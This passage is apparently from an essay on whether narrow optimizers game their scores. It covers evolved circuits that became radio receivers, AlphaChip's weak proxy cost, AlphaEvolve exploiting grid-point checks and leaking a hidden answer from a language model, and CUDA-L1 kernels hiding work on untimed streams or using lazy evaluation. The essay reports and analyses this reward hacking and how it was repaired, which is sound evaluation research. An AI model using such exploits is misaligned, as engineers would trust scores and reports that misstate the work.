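Most of the recent evidence that engineering optimizers game their scores comes from language models that write kernels. These are general models doing a narrow task, so defenders of narrow AI can accept all the kernel results and still argue that they don't apply to narrow systems. Critics need evidence that specialised optimizers game their scores too.

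The line between narrow and general optimizers is less clear when developers train a general model for one job. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, by reinforcement learning on 180 kernel-writing tasks. On 100 other tasks, the share for which it found at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. They call reward hacking "prevalent" in this kind of work, and they added strict rules to catch tricks such as copying the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. Kevin is a general model applied to a narrow task, because although its last stage of training covered only kernel writing, it relies on abilities that QwQ-32B learned from a much wider range of text.

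An evolutionary search over circuits, by contrast, stores candidate designs and their scores, changes the designs at random and keeps those that score higher. It has no model of its evaluator or of anything else.

A mediocre engineer can get top marks on an exam by finding the answer key, or by studying honestly if the exam is a weak guide to engineering ability. Both cases fit the broad definition of proxy gaming, but only the first involves actively exploiting a fault in the exam. The evidence on specialised optimizers includes both kinds of case, and they have different consequences for the safety argument.

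### A circuit that depended on its chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The search could use 100 logic cells in one corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry software can rearrange. The circuit had no clock or external components to time the tones against. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task was impossible.

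A string of 1,800 bits specified each design. The search began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and fed the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 places were filled by mutating and recombining high-scoring strings. Each test took five seconds, so the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

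The final circuit appeared to work perfectly. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, which no digital designer would rely on.

The circuit worked over the 10°C range of temperatures it was exposed to during the search, but made errors when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. He also worried that it would fail on another chip of the same type, and tested this indirectly by moving the final population to a different corner of the same chip. The best design's score fell by about 7% there, but another design came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

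This is a weak example of gaming, because the circuit did tell the tones apart, as Thompson had asked, under the conditions he tested. A manufacturer would also want it to work on every chip and in a cold room, but the score did not cover that. To fix this, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

His scoring formula contains a better example. A circuit that connects its input directly to its output is useless for this task, but it earned a small positive score because the instrument that averaged the voltage responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Thompson found that the search got stuck on these circuits. He fixed this by scaling the readings for the two tones with separate constants, chosen so that a direct connection scored zero. The constants differ by only 0.7%, so an instrument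 error of that size had been enough to stop a blind search from finding anything useful.

### A search for an oscillator that found a radio

The clearest case of active exploitation comes from the same university. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a signal repeating steadily 25,000 times a second. The search could connect ten transistors in any way a board of programmable switches allowed, but it had no capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing.

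The score had two parts:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output signal, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured during the test, and k is a constant. The first part rewards any strong signal, even noise. The second part rewards a steady frequency near the target, and counts only above 60 Hz, to exclude mains hum.

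Layzell included the first part because the search had failed to get started in preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation. A random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate, so rewarding any strong output gave the search something to improve.

Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with a signal of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and changed frequency rapidly. These circuits had apparently become radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby computers. Each test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

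The radio receivers scored well because of faults in the evaluator, without doing what the score was meant to reward. The search that found them had no language, no model of the laboratory and no information about how the score worked. So a system does not have to be general to actively exploit faults in its evaluator.

The experiment also suggests why specialised optimizers may be especially prone to loopholes. A search that starts from random designs needs credit for partial progress, and that credit is easy to earn without solving the task. Thompson needed to give partial credit too, because his earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. When Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding their model, QwQ-32B, for kernels that only compiled or ran, it began producing kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. They could drop the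 partial reward because the model already wrote enough correct kernels to learn from. When they trained a much smaller model, it hacked the reward and failed to learn the task. A specialised optimizer that starts with no ability often needs partial credit to learn at all.

Bird and Layzell also report circuits that depended on equipment outside the intended design. Some used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Others worked until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. This complicates the premise of limited reach, since the researchers had not anticipated these influences. But the influence ran from the equipment to the circuits. The radio circuits picked up the computers' signals without affecting the computers.

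A defender can object that both experiments removed the restrictions engineers normally impose. The researchers did this to see what evolution would do with the full physics of the hardware. A search that tests its designs in simulation could not have found the radio unless the simulator included radio waves, although it could still exploit errors in the simulator. Bird and Layzell accept that constraints make evolved circuits easier to understand, but point out that imposing them also means losing the advantages of unconventional design. People who want narrow AI to find better designs than humans do will often face the same choice.

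### Chip placement

Chip placement uses more modern specialised optimizers and attracts much more commercial interest. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memories, and often millions of small logic cells. Engineers arrange them to make the finished chip fast, small and power-efficient. They can measure these qualities properly only after placing every cell and routing the wires. *See it to Place it*, a 2026 paper discussed below, says that this whole process can take weeks for a realistic design.

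In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a neural network that places macros one at a time, which Google later named AlphaChip. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a quick estimate of quality as the reward. Once the network has placed every macro, a simple method positions clusters of logic cells, and a program calculates the proxy cost. In the experiments described below, it was:

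proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength estimates how much wire the layout needs, density measures how tightly its parts are packed, and congestion estimates how crowded the wires will be. Lower is better for all three. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that such feedback need not be accurate. It reports that the method's shortcuts, such as grouping cells into clusters, save a lot of time without seriously harming the feedback's quality.

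*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared this proxy with results from a commercial tool that completes the layout. The current version, revised to answer Google's objections, includes a processor design called BlackParrot in an older 45-nanometre technology and a newer 7-nanometre one. The table gives total negative slack, the sum of how late signals arrive across the chip, so values closer to zero are better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that improve the score.

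| Who placed the macros | Proxy cost, 45 nm | Total negative slack, 45 nm | Proxy cost, 7 nm | Total negative slack, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | −1,203 ns | 1.044 | −2,044 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | −1,487 ns | 0.908 | −1,449 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | −3,013 ns | 0.808 | −425 ns |
| Human experts | 1.263 | −322 ns | 1.186 | −357 ns |

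As the three optimizers' proxy cost improved, their timing got worse at 45 nanometres and better at 7 nanometres. The human experts had the worst proxy cost of the four and the best timing in both cases. The 7-nanometre result makes it less likely that the optimizers were exploiting a fault, which the 45-nanometre result, the starkest in the paper, would suggest on its own. The proxy has no term for timing, so it is not very surprising that timing doesn't always improve with it.

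Cheng and colleagues also took 30 AlphaChip placements of a single 7-nanometre design, all with proxy costs below 1.0, and used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the proxy ranked them. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. The proxy's correlation was 0.40 with the length of the final wiring, 0.32 with power and 0.09 with total negative slack, a measure of timing. Leaving ties aside, the last figure means that the placement with the lower proxy cost has the better timing in only about 55% of pairs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that using this proxy as an optimization target is not a sound design strategy.

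Other data in the same paper are more favorable to the proxy. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design to see how much the results varied. In 31 of the 36 pairs of runs, the placement with the lower proxy cost also had less total negative slack. The same was true of 29 of the 45 pairs from ten runs of simulated annealing. These samples are small, but they suggest that a single correlation of 0.09 is not enough to judge the proxy.

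### Google's defence of the proxy

The first version of the assessment had already reported weak correlations on a 45-nanometre design. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the overall proxy correlated weakly but positively with every final measure except cell area, which their method treats as a fixed limit and does not optimize. They added that machine learning often uses weak proxies. For example, language models are trained to predict the next word, and success at that is a noisy measure of what people want from them.

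They also objected to the study's design. It included only placements with a proxy cost below 0.9, which left out most of the critics' own results. It used one design in an old technology, for which the proxy's weights probably needed changing. Work on AutoDMP, a separate placement method that used similar costs, had found that those costs correlated with the final measures.

The revised study answers the objection about old technology, at least for one design. It still uses a cut-off, though a looser one, and correlations usually shrink when a study includes only good candidates. For example, height seems to matter much less for scoring among professional basketball players than in the general population. The proxy could therefore be good at separating terrible layouts from decent ones but poor at ranking the decent ones. Such a proxy is enough to guide early training, but a strong optimizer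 searches mostly among decent layouts, where the proxy helps least.

Most of the wider dispute is about whether AlphaChip beats other methods. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, argues that it lags behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. Goldie and colleagues reply that its critics did not pre-train the network, gave it too little computing power and stopped training too early. Cheng and colleagues have since used Google's pre-trained network and trained for twice the suggested number of iterations, and still find simulated annealing and human experts better overall. AlphaChip could win or lose such a comparison whether its proxy is good or poor, so the result is weak evidence about whether it games that proxy.

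Goldie and colleagues report that Google's chips include dozens of AlphaChip layouts, including 25 in one generation of its AI processors. They also describe a blind comparison on 20 blocks from one of these processors, in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, ahead of human experts and two commercial tools. These are the company's own reports, and outsiders can't check them because the designs are secret. If they are accurate, a weak proxy still produced useful layouts, because engineers compared the results on what they cared about before choosing. That supports the defenders' view that an imperfect score need not lead to a bad product.

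### Later placement studies

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng et al., 2024) found the same weakness in related proxies. It tested six AI placement methods on 20 circuits and carried each design through to a finished layout. Methods with excellent intermediate scores often gave unsatisfactory final results, and those scores correlated only weakly with final performance, power and area.

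Many of these methods minimize half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of connected parts, a program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and takes half its perimeter as an estimate of the wire needed. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) explains that this estimate often covers only the macros, leaving out most of the chip, because there are a few hundred macros but millions of ordinary cells. Including the cells gives a score closer to final performance, but the paper warns that both scores may fail to reflect the finished chip accurately. *PPAPlace* (2026) cites recent benchmarking that found almost no correlation between wirelength and final timing, and in which all six AI methods tested did worse than a conventional baseline.

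General models now do the same job. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses a vision-language model to guide an evolutionary search for macro placements. It also optimizes wirelength, partly because the full process is too slow to run inside the search. It defends this choice on the grounds that wirelength directly targets physical causes of final performance. Replacing a specialised optimizer with a general one does not make the proxy better or worse.

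In these placement results, the evaluators calculated wirelength and congestion roughly as intended, and the optimizers did reduce them. None of the results shows an optimizer finding and exploiting a fault the way the radio circuits did. The usual consequence is a working layout that is worse than its score suggests. This is much less alarming than a kernel that does nothing, but it can be harder to notice because the layout doesn't look broken.

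### When the evaluator is a trained network

Engineers often replace a slow simulation or laboratory test with a surrogate model, a network trained to predict the result. An optimizer then searches for the designs with the best predictions. Researchers use this approach for proteins, materials and aircraft wings as well as chips. The network is least reliable on unusual designs, so the optimizer can exploit its errors by choosing designs that it wrongly scores highly.

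Suppose a wing has one adjustable setting, x, and engineers have tested values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its true performance is 2x − x², which rises until x reaches 1 and then falls. The engineers fit a straight line to their results, and the best fit is x + 1/6. Within the tested range, this surrogate is never wrong by more than 1/6, and it ranks every pair of designs correctly. If an optimizer can then choose any value up to 2, it will choose 2, because the line keeps rising. The surrogate predicts a performance of about 2.17 there, but the true performance is 0, as bad as the worst design the engineers tested.

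A surrogate score can therefore correlate perfectly with the goal on every tested design and still be easy to exploit. In chip placement, the score correlates poorly with the goal, but there is no clear exploitation. So a good correlation on past designs isn't enough to show that a score is safe to optimize, and a poor one isn't evidence that an optimizer has exploited it.

*PPAPlace* shows how replacing a weak proxy can give an optimizer a new one to exploit. In its study of ten circuits, wirelength and early timing estimates predicted final timing poorly. Measurements taken after global routing, when software has planned the rough paths of the wires, gave the best balance between accuracy and computation. The method trains a surrogate model on those measurements, and the optimizer uses the surrogate's gradients, which indicate how to move each macro to improve the prediction.

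The prediction should track timing much more closely than wirelength does. But following the gradient improves the prediction whether the layout is getting better or the prediction is wrong. *PPAPlace* uses the surrogate as one objective among others, or to adjust a layout produced by another method. Both uses may keep the search close to ordinary layouts, where the network is more reliable. The wing example shows only that exploitation is possible. How often it happens depends largely on how far the optimizer can move from tested designs.

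### What narrowness changes

Because of the radio circuits, defenders can't dismiss proxy gaming as a side effect of building general models.

The evidence on specialised optimizers is too thin to estimate how often they exploit their evaluators in ordinary engineering, or whether they do so less than language models. It includes a few clear cases of exploitation, from experiments in the 1990s and early 2000s that deliberately left evolution unconstrained, and a larger set of chip-placement results that mostly show a weak proxy. Bird and Layzell say that "some" circuits picked up radio signals but give no number. The rates measured in kernel benchmarks apply to the language models tested, and applying them to an evolutionary search or a placement network would be a guess.

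General models can also game a score in ways that a blind search is unlikely to find. An evolutionary search could plausibly find a kernel that returns its input, but GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut also included a genuine routine for input sizes that the benchmark never tested. Writing that routine required knowledge of what a kernel is normally for, and because it added nothing to the score, a search that selects only on the score would not favor it.

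A language model can also read a description of its test and write a complete exploit in one attempt. An evolutionary search usually has to build an exploit through small changes that each raise the score, or at least don't lower it much. Exploits that require several coordinated changes at once should therefore be harder for it to reach, though an enormous number of quick trials could partly make up for this. If training a model to game one task makes it behave badly in others, that is a risk for general models, since a chip-placement network performs only one task.

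This does not weaken the argument that narrow systems are easier to control. But an optimizer's narrowness is no reason to trust its high score more than the same score from a general model. In either case, engineers need to know what the evaluator measures and how it behaves on the unusual designs that a search tends to find.

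## Whether an exact evaluator removes the gap

Scores for chip layouts are estimates, and a surrogate network can be wrong about designs unlike its training data. Evaluators for kernels and mathematical constructions can usually calculate scores almost exactly. If gaming came only from inaccurate scores, these evaluators should remove most of it.

An evaluator can calculate its score exactly and still be wrong about the design. It may test only some of the inputs that matter (a coverage gap) or measure something other than what the engineers want (a target gap). The candidate may also run on the same machine as the test and alter the measurement (an isolation gap). The ReLU kernel that returned its input passed because of a coverage gap, since the evaluator never tried a negative number.

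### Checking some inputs and assuming the rest

Suppose an evaluator has to confirm that a function is never negative between 0 and 1, and it checks the values at 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at all of those points and negative everywhere in between, so it passes the check. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because a function that oscillates faster can pass that too.

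A limit on steepness solves this. If the function's slope never exceeds L in magnitude and the grid points are h apart, every x is within h/2 of a grid point, so the function can't fall more than L × h/2 below the nearest checked value. An evaluator that requires a value of at least L × h/2 at every grid point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative anywhere on the interval. It also rejects some functions that are never negative but fall short of that margin at a grid point.

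Optimizers do find gaps like this. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs that search for mathematical objects, runs the programs, and keeps those whose objects score best. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. They report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the evaluator, such as checking conditions like positivity only at separate points.

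They describe one exploit and its repair in detail, in a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some pairs. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs joined by a line, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. Each edge density has a smallest possible triangle density. Mathematicians already know the formula for the curve of these minimums, so the team could see whether AlphaEvolve would rediscover the curve without being told what the problem was.

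AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs (strictly, mathematical objects that stand for very large graphs). The evaluator calculated each graph's two densities, plotted the 100 results, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area was better. AlphaEvolve soon got a smaller area than the known optimum, which should have been impossible.

The evaluator had the right points but wrongly joined them with straight lines. A graph with an edge density of 1/2 can have no triangles, and one with an edge density of 2/3 can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. Halfway between, at an edge density of 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 1/9, or about 0.111. The true minimum is about 0.119, so the evaluator was giving credit for graphs that can't exist. The true curve bulges above straight lines like this one, and AlphaEvolve had placed its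 points where the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

The repair used a limit on steepness. If ρ and ρ′ are two edge densities with ρ ≤ ρ′, and C is the smallest possible triangle density, then:

C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ)

From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and scored the area below all of them. In the example, this gives 2/9 at an edge density of 7/12. This value is much too high, but it falls as AlphaEvolve adds points and never goes below the true minimum. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

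The new evaluator is still inexact between the points, but its errors always count against the candidate. A search can't exploit these errors, although it may miss a good design because of them. Georgiev and colleagues took the same approach to a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round the corners of a corridor. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa at 1.84 but claim only 1.81, the volume they could verify stays inside the corridor throughout.

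Another way to close a coverage gap is to restrict the candidates. On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated an integral numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The score depends on the smallest value of ∫f(x)f(x + t)dx as t varies. For such a step function, this integral changes linearly between values of t that are multiples of the step width, so checking those multiples covers every t.

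A coverage gap can produce a poor result even when nothing looks like cheating. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a method of tiling an n × n grid, under certain rules, with as few rectangles as possible. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found a method that was optimal for all perfect squares but inconsistent for other values of n.

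### How much random testing proves

Engineers rarely have a usable limit on how steeply a kernel's output can change, so they usually test kernels on random inputs. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels for the KernelBench tasks. They compared each kernel with the reference on 1,000 random inputs because they had found the five used in earlier work insufficient.

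If a kernel gives wrong answers on a fraction p of inputs, it passes N independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^N. A kernel that is wrong on 45% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing five tests. With 1,000 tests, a kernel with the same chance of passing is wrong on only about 0.3% of inputs. More tests therefore catch much lower error rates in a single kernel, but a search tries many kernels. If it produces 1,000 kernels that are each wrong on 0.3% of inputs, about 50 will pass all 1,000 tests.

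The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use. The ReLU shortcut is correct on every number between 0 and 1, so testing a million more numbers from that range would not have exposed it.

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve have the same difficulty with their test cases. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, studied a process that repeatedly simplifies the badly behaved points of a geometric shape. To show that such a process always ends, mathematicians look for a ranking function, a measure of complexity that keeps going down. AlphaEvolve found one that had no violations on 71 test cases. Bérczi based a conjecture on it, then found a counterexample. He extended the tests to 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a new function that passed all of them. He presents what followed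 as conjectures, and 100 successes can't support a stronger claim.

Bérczi's other experiments, in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), made the tests harder to pass by luck. The answers to these combinatorial problems shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices such as how someone numbers the points of a graph, so the evaluator randomly scrambled each problem several times and usually took the worst score, or something close to it. With an average, a method that worked only for convenient numberings could still have scored well.

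### Measuring the wrong thing accurately

A kernel can give the right answer on every input and still get a misleadingly short time. A GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench timed only the main stream. During CUDA-L1's training, the model began writing kernels that created extra streams and did their work there. The timing was accurate for the main stream, but the engineers wanted the time for the whole computation.

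Li and colleagues found this in 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%). It produced an apparent overall speedup of 18×, which they describe as entirely artificial. Their fix makes the main stream wait for all other streams before the timer stops.

A short calculation shows how such a small change can produce such a large number. If a kernel's real speedup is r and it moves a fraction f of its running time off the timed stream, its apparent speedup is:

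r / (1 − f)

A kernel that is no faster than PyTorch but moves 90% of its work elsewhere appears to be 10 times as fast. As f approaches 1, the apparent speedup grows without limit. A few such kernels can also dominate an average. If the 18× is a mean over all 250 kernels, and the other 168 were about 3 times as fast as PyTorch, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50×. (The final system, trained after the repairs, has a mean speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×.)

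More test inputs would not have helped, because the answers were already correct, and neither would a more precise clock. Li and colleagues had already taken steps to deal with random variation in the hardware. They gave each test its own GPU, ran the kernel and the reference in random order, and measured each candidate for 30 minutes. If a speedup was above 3×, they repeated the test on another GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two differed by less than 10%. But a kernel that hides its work on another stream will do the same on the second GPU, so it will pass.

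In mathematics, a target gap can appear when the goal concerns infinitely large objects. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find sets of N numbers, modulo a prime, that produce few distinct sums and few distinct products. Mathematicians care about how these counts grow as N increases without limit, and the best known constructions give about N^1.5. With primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the construction and concluded that the improvement was an artifact of N being small.

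The researchers think the construction resembles an older one whose advantage fades at a rate that depends on log log N, which grows very slowly. In these experiments N was about 32,000, so log log N was about 2.3. Doubling log log N would take an N with 47 digits. The evaluator counted the sums and products correctly, but no evaluator that works by counting could reach values of N large enough to show the advantage fading.

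### Sharing a machine with the candidate

In the examples so far, the candidate had no way to affect the evaluator, but CUDA-L1 also produced kernels that did affect it. One trick was lazy evaluation. Instead of multiplying two matrices, the kernel returned a placeholder object containing the inputs and code for multiplying them later. The clock stopped as soon as the kernel returned the placeholder. When the evaluator then compared the output with the reference, it triggered the multiplication and got the correct answer.

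This worked because the evaluator ran the candidate's code while handling the candidate's output. Li and colleagues now require the output to be a standard PyTorch tensor (a plain array of numbers) with memory already allocated on the correct device.

In another trick, the kernel stored each answer under the memory address of its input. When a later input occupied the same address, the kernel returned the old answer, which it could do because the tests were not fully isolated from each other. The old answer should have failed the correctness check, since the new input contained different numbers. But the check accepts any answer within a certain tolerance, and in a few cases the old answer was close enough.

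A candidate can also get information from the inputs the evaluator gives it. In Bérczi's early runs, the ranking function received signals that changed with time, such as, in a sense, the number of steps already taken. AlphaEvolve used them to cheat, since a function that counts down always decreases, whatever happens to the shape. Bérczi then restricted the inputs to a fixed set of numbers describing the current state and required identical inputs to produce identical outputs.

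In one guessing game, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified a hidden mathematical function. For a penalty, the program could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had the answer and instructions not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found phrasings that sometimes made the model mention the function, and the best programs became those that got the leak fastest. Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by allowing only "yes" or "no" as replies.

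Engineers can close much of an isolation gap by running the candidate in a separate process and accepting only plain data from it. Timing is harder to isolate, because a kernel has to run on the GPU that the clock is measuring. Bird and Layzell found a similar problem in hardware when their circuits used a nearby oscilloscope and soldering iron.

### What selection does to small errors

Suppose engineers have closed these gaps as well as they can, and the score is nearly right for nearly every design. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of error that remains.

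James Smith and Robert Winkler described the most familiar effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose someone makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and chooses the option with the highest estimate. On average, that option will turn out worse than estimated, because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is favourable. With three equally good options and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner is overrated by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this by moving each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and moving less reliable estimates further.

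This is one of four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Scott Garrabrant set out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and that Manheim summarizes in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*:

- Regressional: selection favours errors in the score, as in the optimizer's curse.
- Extremal: designs with extreme scores may be very different from the ordinary designs on which the proxy seemed to work.
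- Causal: acting on the proxy changes how it relates to the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims takes advantage of the fact that someone is selecting on the proxy.

Regressional error is often harmless in engineering. As an illustration, suppose that the true quality Q of a random design follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator reports S = Q + E, where E is an independent normal error with standard deviation σ = 0.1. Among designs with a score of s, the average error is:

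s × σ² / (1 + σ²)

The best of 1,000 random designs scores about 3.26 on average. This score overstates its true quality by 3.26 × 0.01/1.01, or about 0.03, so the engineers have a very good design with a true quality of about 3.23.

Suppose instead that one design in 10,000 triggers a fault in the evaluator and outscores every design that does not. Assume that the mean true quality of these designs is 0, the average for all designs. A random search that tries n designs includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n. This probability is 9.5% for 1,000 designs and over 99.99% for 100,000.

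This table compares the two illustrations. The last column keeps the small normal error and adds the fault.

| Designs tried | How much the winner is overrated with normal error only | Chance that the search includes a faulty design | Average true quality of the winner when faults exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 1.0% | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 9.5% | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.038 | 63% | 1.41 |
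| 100,000 | 0.044 | 99.995% | about 0 |

When the evaluator has only normal error, searching harder keeps producing better designs, and the overrating barely grows. More search also helps at first when the evaluator has the fault, but then it destroys nearly all the benefit. This extremal effect matches the critics' claim that better optimizers can have less trustworthy scores.

Ordinary validation would probably miss it. If the engineers checked the score against true quality on 100 random designs, there would be a 99% chance that none of the designs was faulty. They would see a correlation of about 0.995 and might reasonably conclude that the evaluator was excellent, which would be true unless they used it to search.

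The illustration assumes a random search. A search that follows improvements in the score might reach a fault much sooner if partial rewards lead towards it, or never reach it if the fault is isolated. For extremal effects, Manheim advises moving slowly and checking externally before going far along an optimization path, particularly where there is no earlier data.

### Errors with heavy tails

The fault is an extreme case of a heavy tail, in which the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. When errors have a light tail, as in a normal distribution, large ones quickly become extremely rare.

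In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions of outputs. They hope that this limits gaming. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high quality. It also proves that with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the original model.

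A model can raise its average score by producing a very rare, enormously overrated output slightly more often. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the model changes only enough to produce them once in 100,000 outputs, its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of 50. In the heavy-tailed case, 99,999 outputs in every 100,000 are as good or bad as before, and the penalty barely increases.

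This result adds to the table above by showing that keeping an optimizer close to familiar behaviour is not always enough protection. But it concerns which policies exist, and doesn't show that training will find them. It also depends on the distribution of errors. The paper's tests of reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, gave results consistent with light-tailed errors.

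Kernel timing looks like a worse case. The hardware limits how fast a kernel can run, but a kernel that hides its work from the timer can bring the measured time close to zero. Measurement errors can therefore be far larger than any real improvement. Engineers can remove the largest errors by rejecting any time below the hardware's theoretical minimum, which would have caught the 374× ReLU kernel. They would still miss a kernel that was measured as 1.5× faster but was actually no faster.

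### Formal proof as the limiting case

Formal proof is the most complete way to close a coverage gap. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a precise language, and a small trusted program checks every step. A proof that a kernel f is equivalent to a reference g establishes that f(x) = g(x) for every x in a stated range, so no search can find an input in that range where they differ.

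Requiring a proof of correctness would rule out the ReLU shortcut, provided that the theorem covered negative numbers. If it covered only numbers between 0 and 1, the shortcut would be provably correct. Someone has to write the theorem, and an optimizer can still game whatever they leave out.

Rounding makes the theorem hard to state correctly. GPT-5.5's variance kernel would pass a proof about real numbers because its formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but the kernel loses accuracy to rounding. Requiring results to match down to the last bit would be too strict. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and fast parallel kernels often change the order. A useful theorem therefore has to state a tolerance and the range of inputs over which it holds, and engineers have to choose both.

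Proof of equivalence also gives no protection against a bad reference. In the three KernelBench tasks whose reference always returns zeros, a kernel that does no work could be proved equivalent. Specifications can also be incomplete in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order, so a proof that a sorting program is correct must also show that the output contains the same items as the input.

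Proving equivalence also doesn't establish speed. If the CUDA-L1 kernels that used extra streams gave the right answers, proving this would not have corrected their false speedups. Engineers would still need a separate evaluator for timing, which would have its own gaps.

The proof checker is itself a program, and a candidate may pass it without proving the required theorem. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof and gives a warning. It also lets users add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, and a single contradictory axiom makes every theorem provable. An evaluator that checks only whether a file compiles can therefore pass a worthless proof. It also needs to check that the theorem is the one the engineers asked for and that the proof uses only approved axioms. Checking these two things is a much smaller task than checking a kernel on every input, which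 is an advantage of formal proof.

Bérczi writes of AlphaEvolve that "correctness is inseparable from the specification of the scoring function." Formal proof still depends on the specification, but it puts the specification into a statement that people can read and criticize. It is the best exact evaluator available to defenders of narrow AI, because an optimizer can exploit mainly what the statement omits, rather than the many cases that a test might not try.

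It also takes substantial resources and is often unavailable. Georgiev and colleagues used it for a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional space with p³ points, AlphaEvolve found sets of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The evaluator had tested only some primes, so the general claim needed a proof. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, wrote such proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and in one case AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean.

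The method failed in four dimensions. The proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The size of the sets also had no exact formula, so the team couldn't compare the claimed size with the computed one. The mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

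## Whether gamed results are noticed

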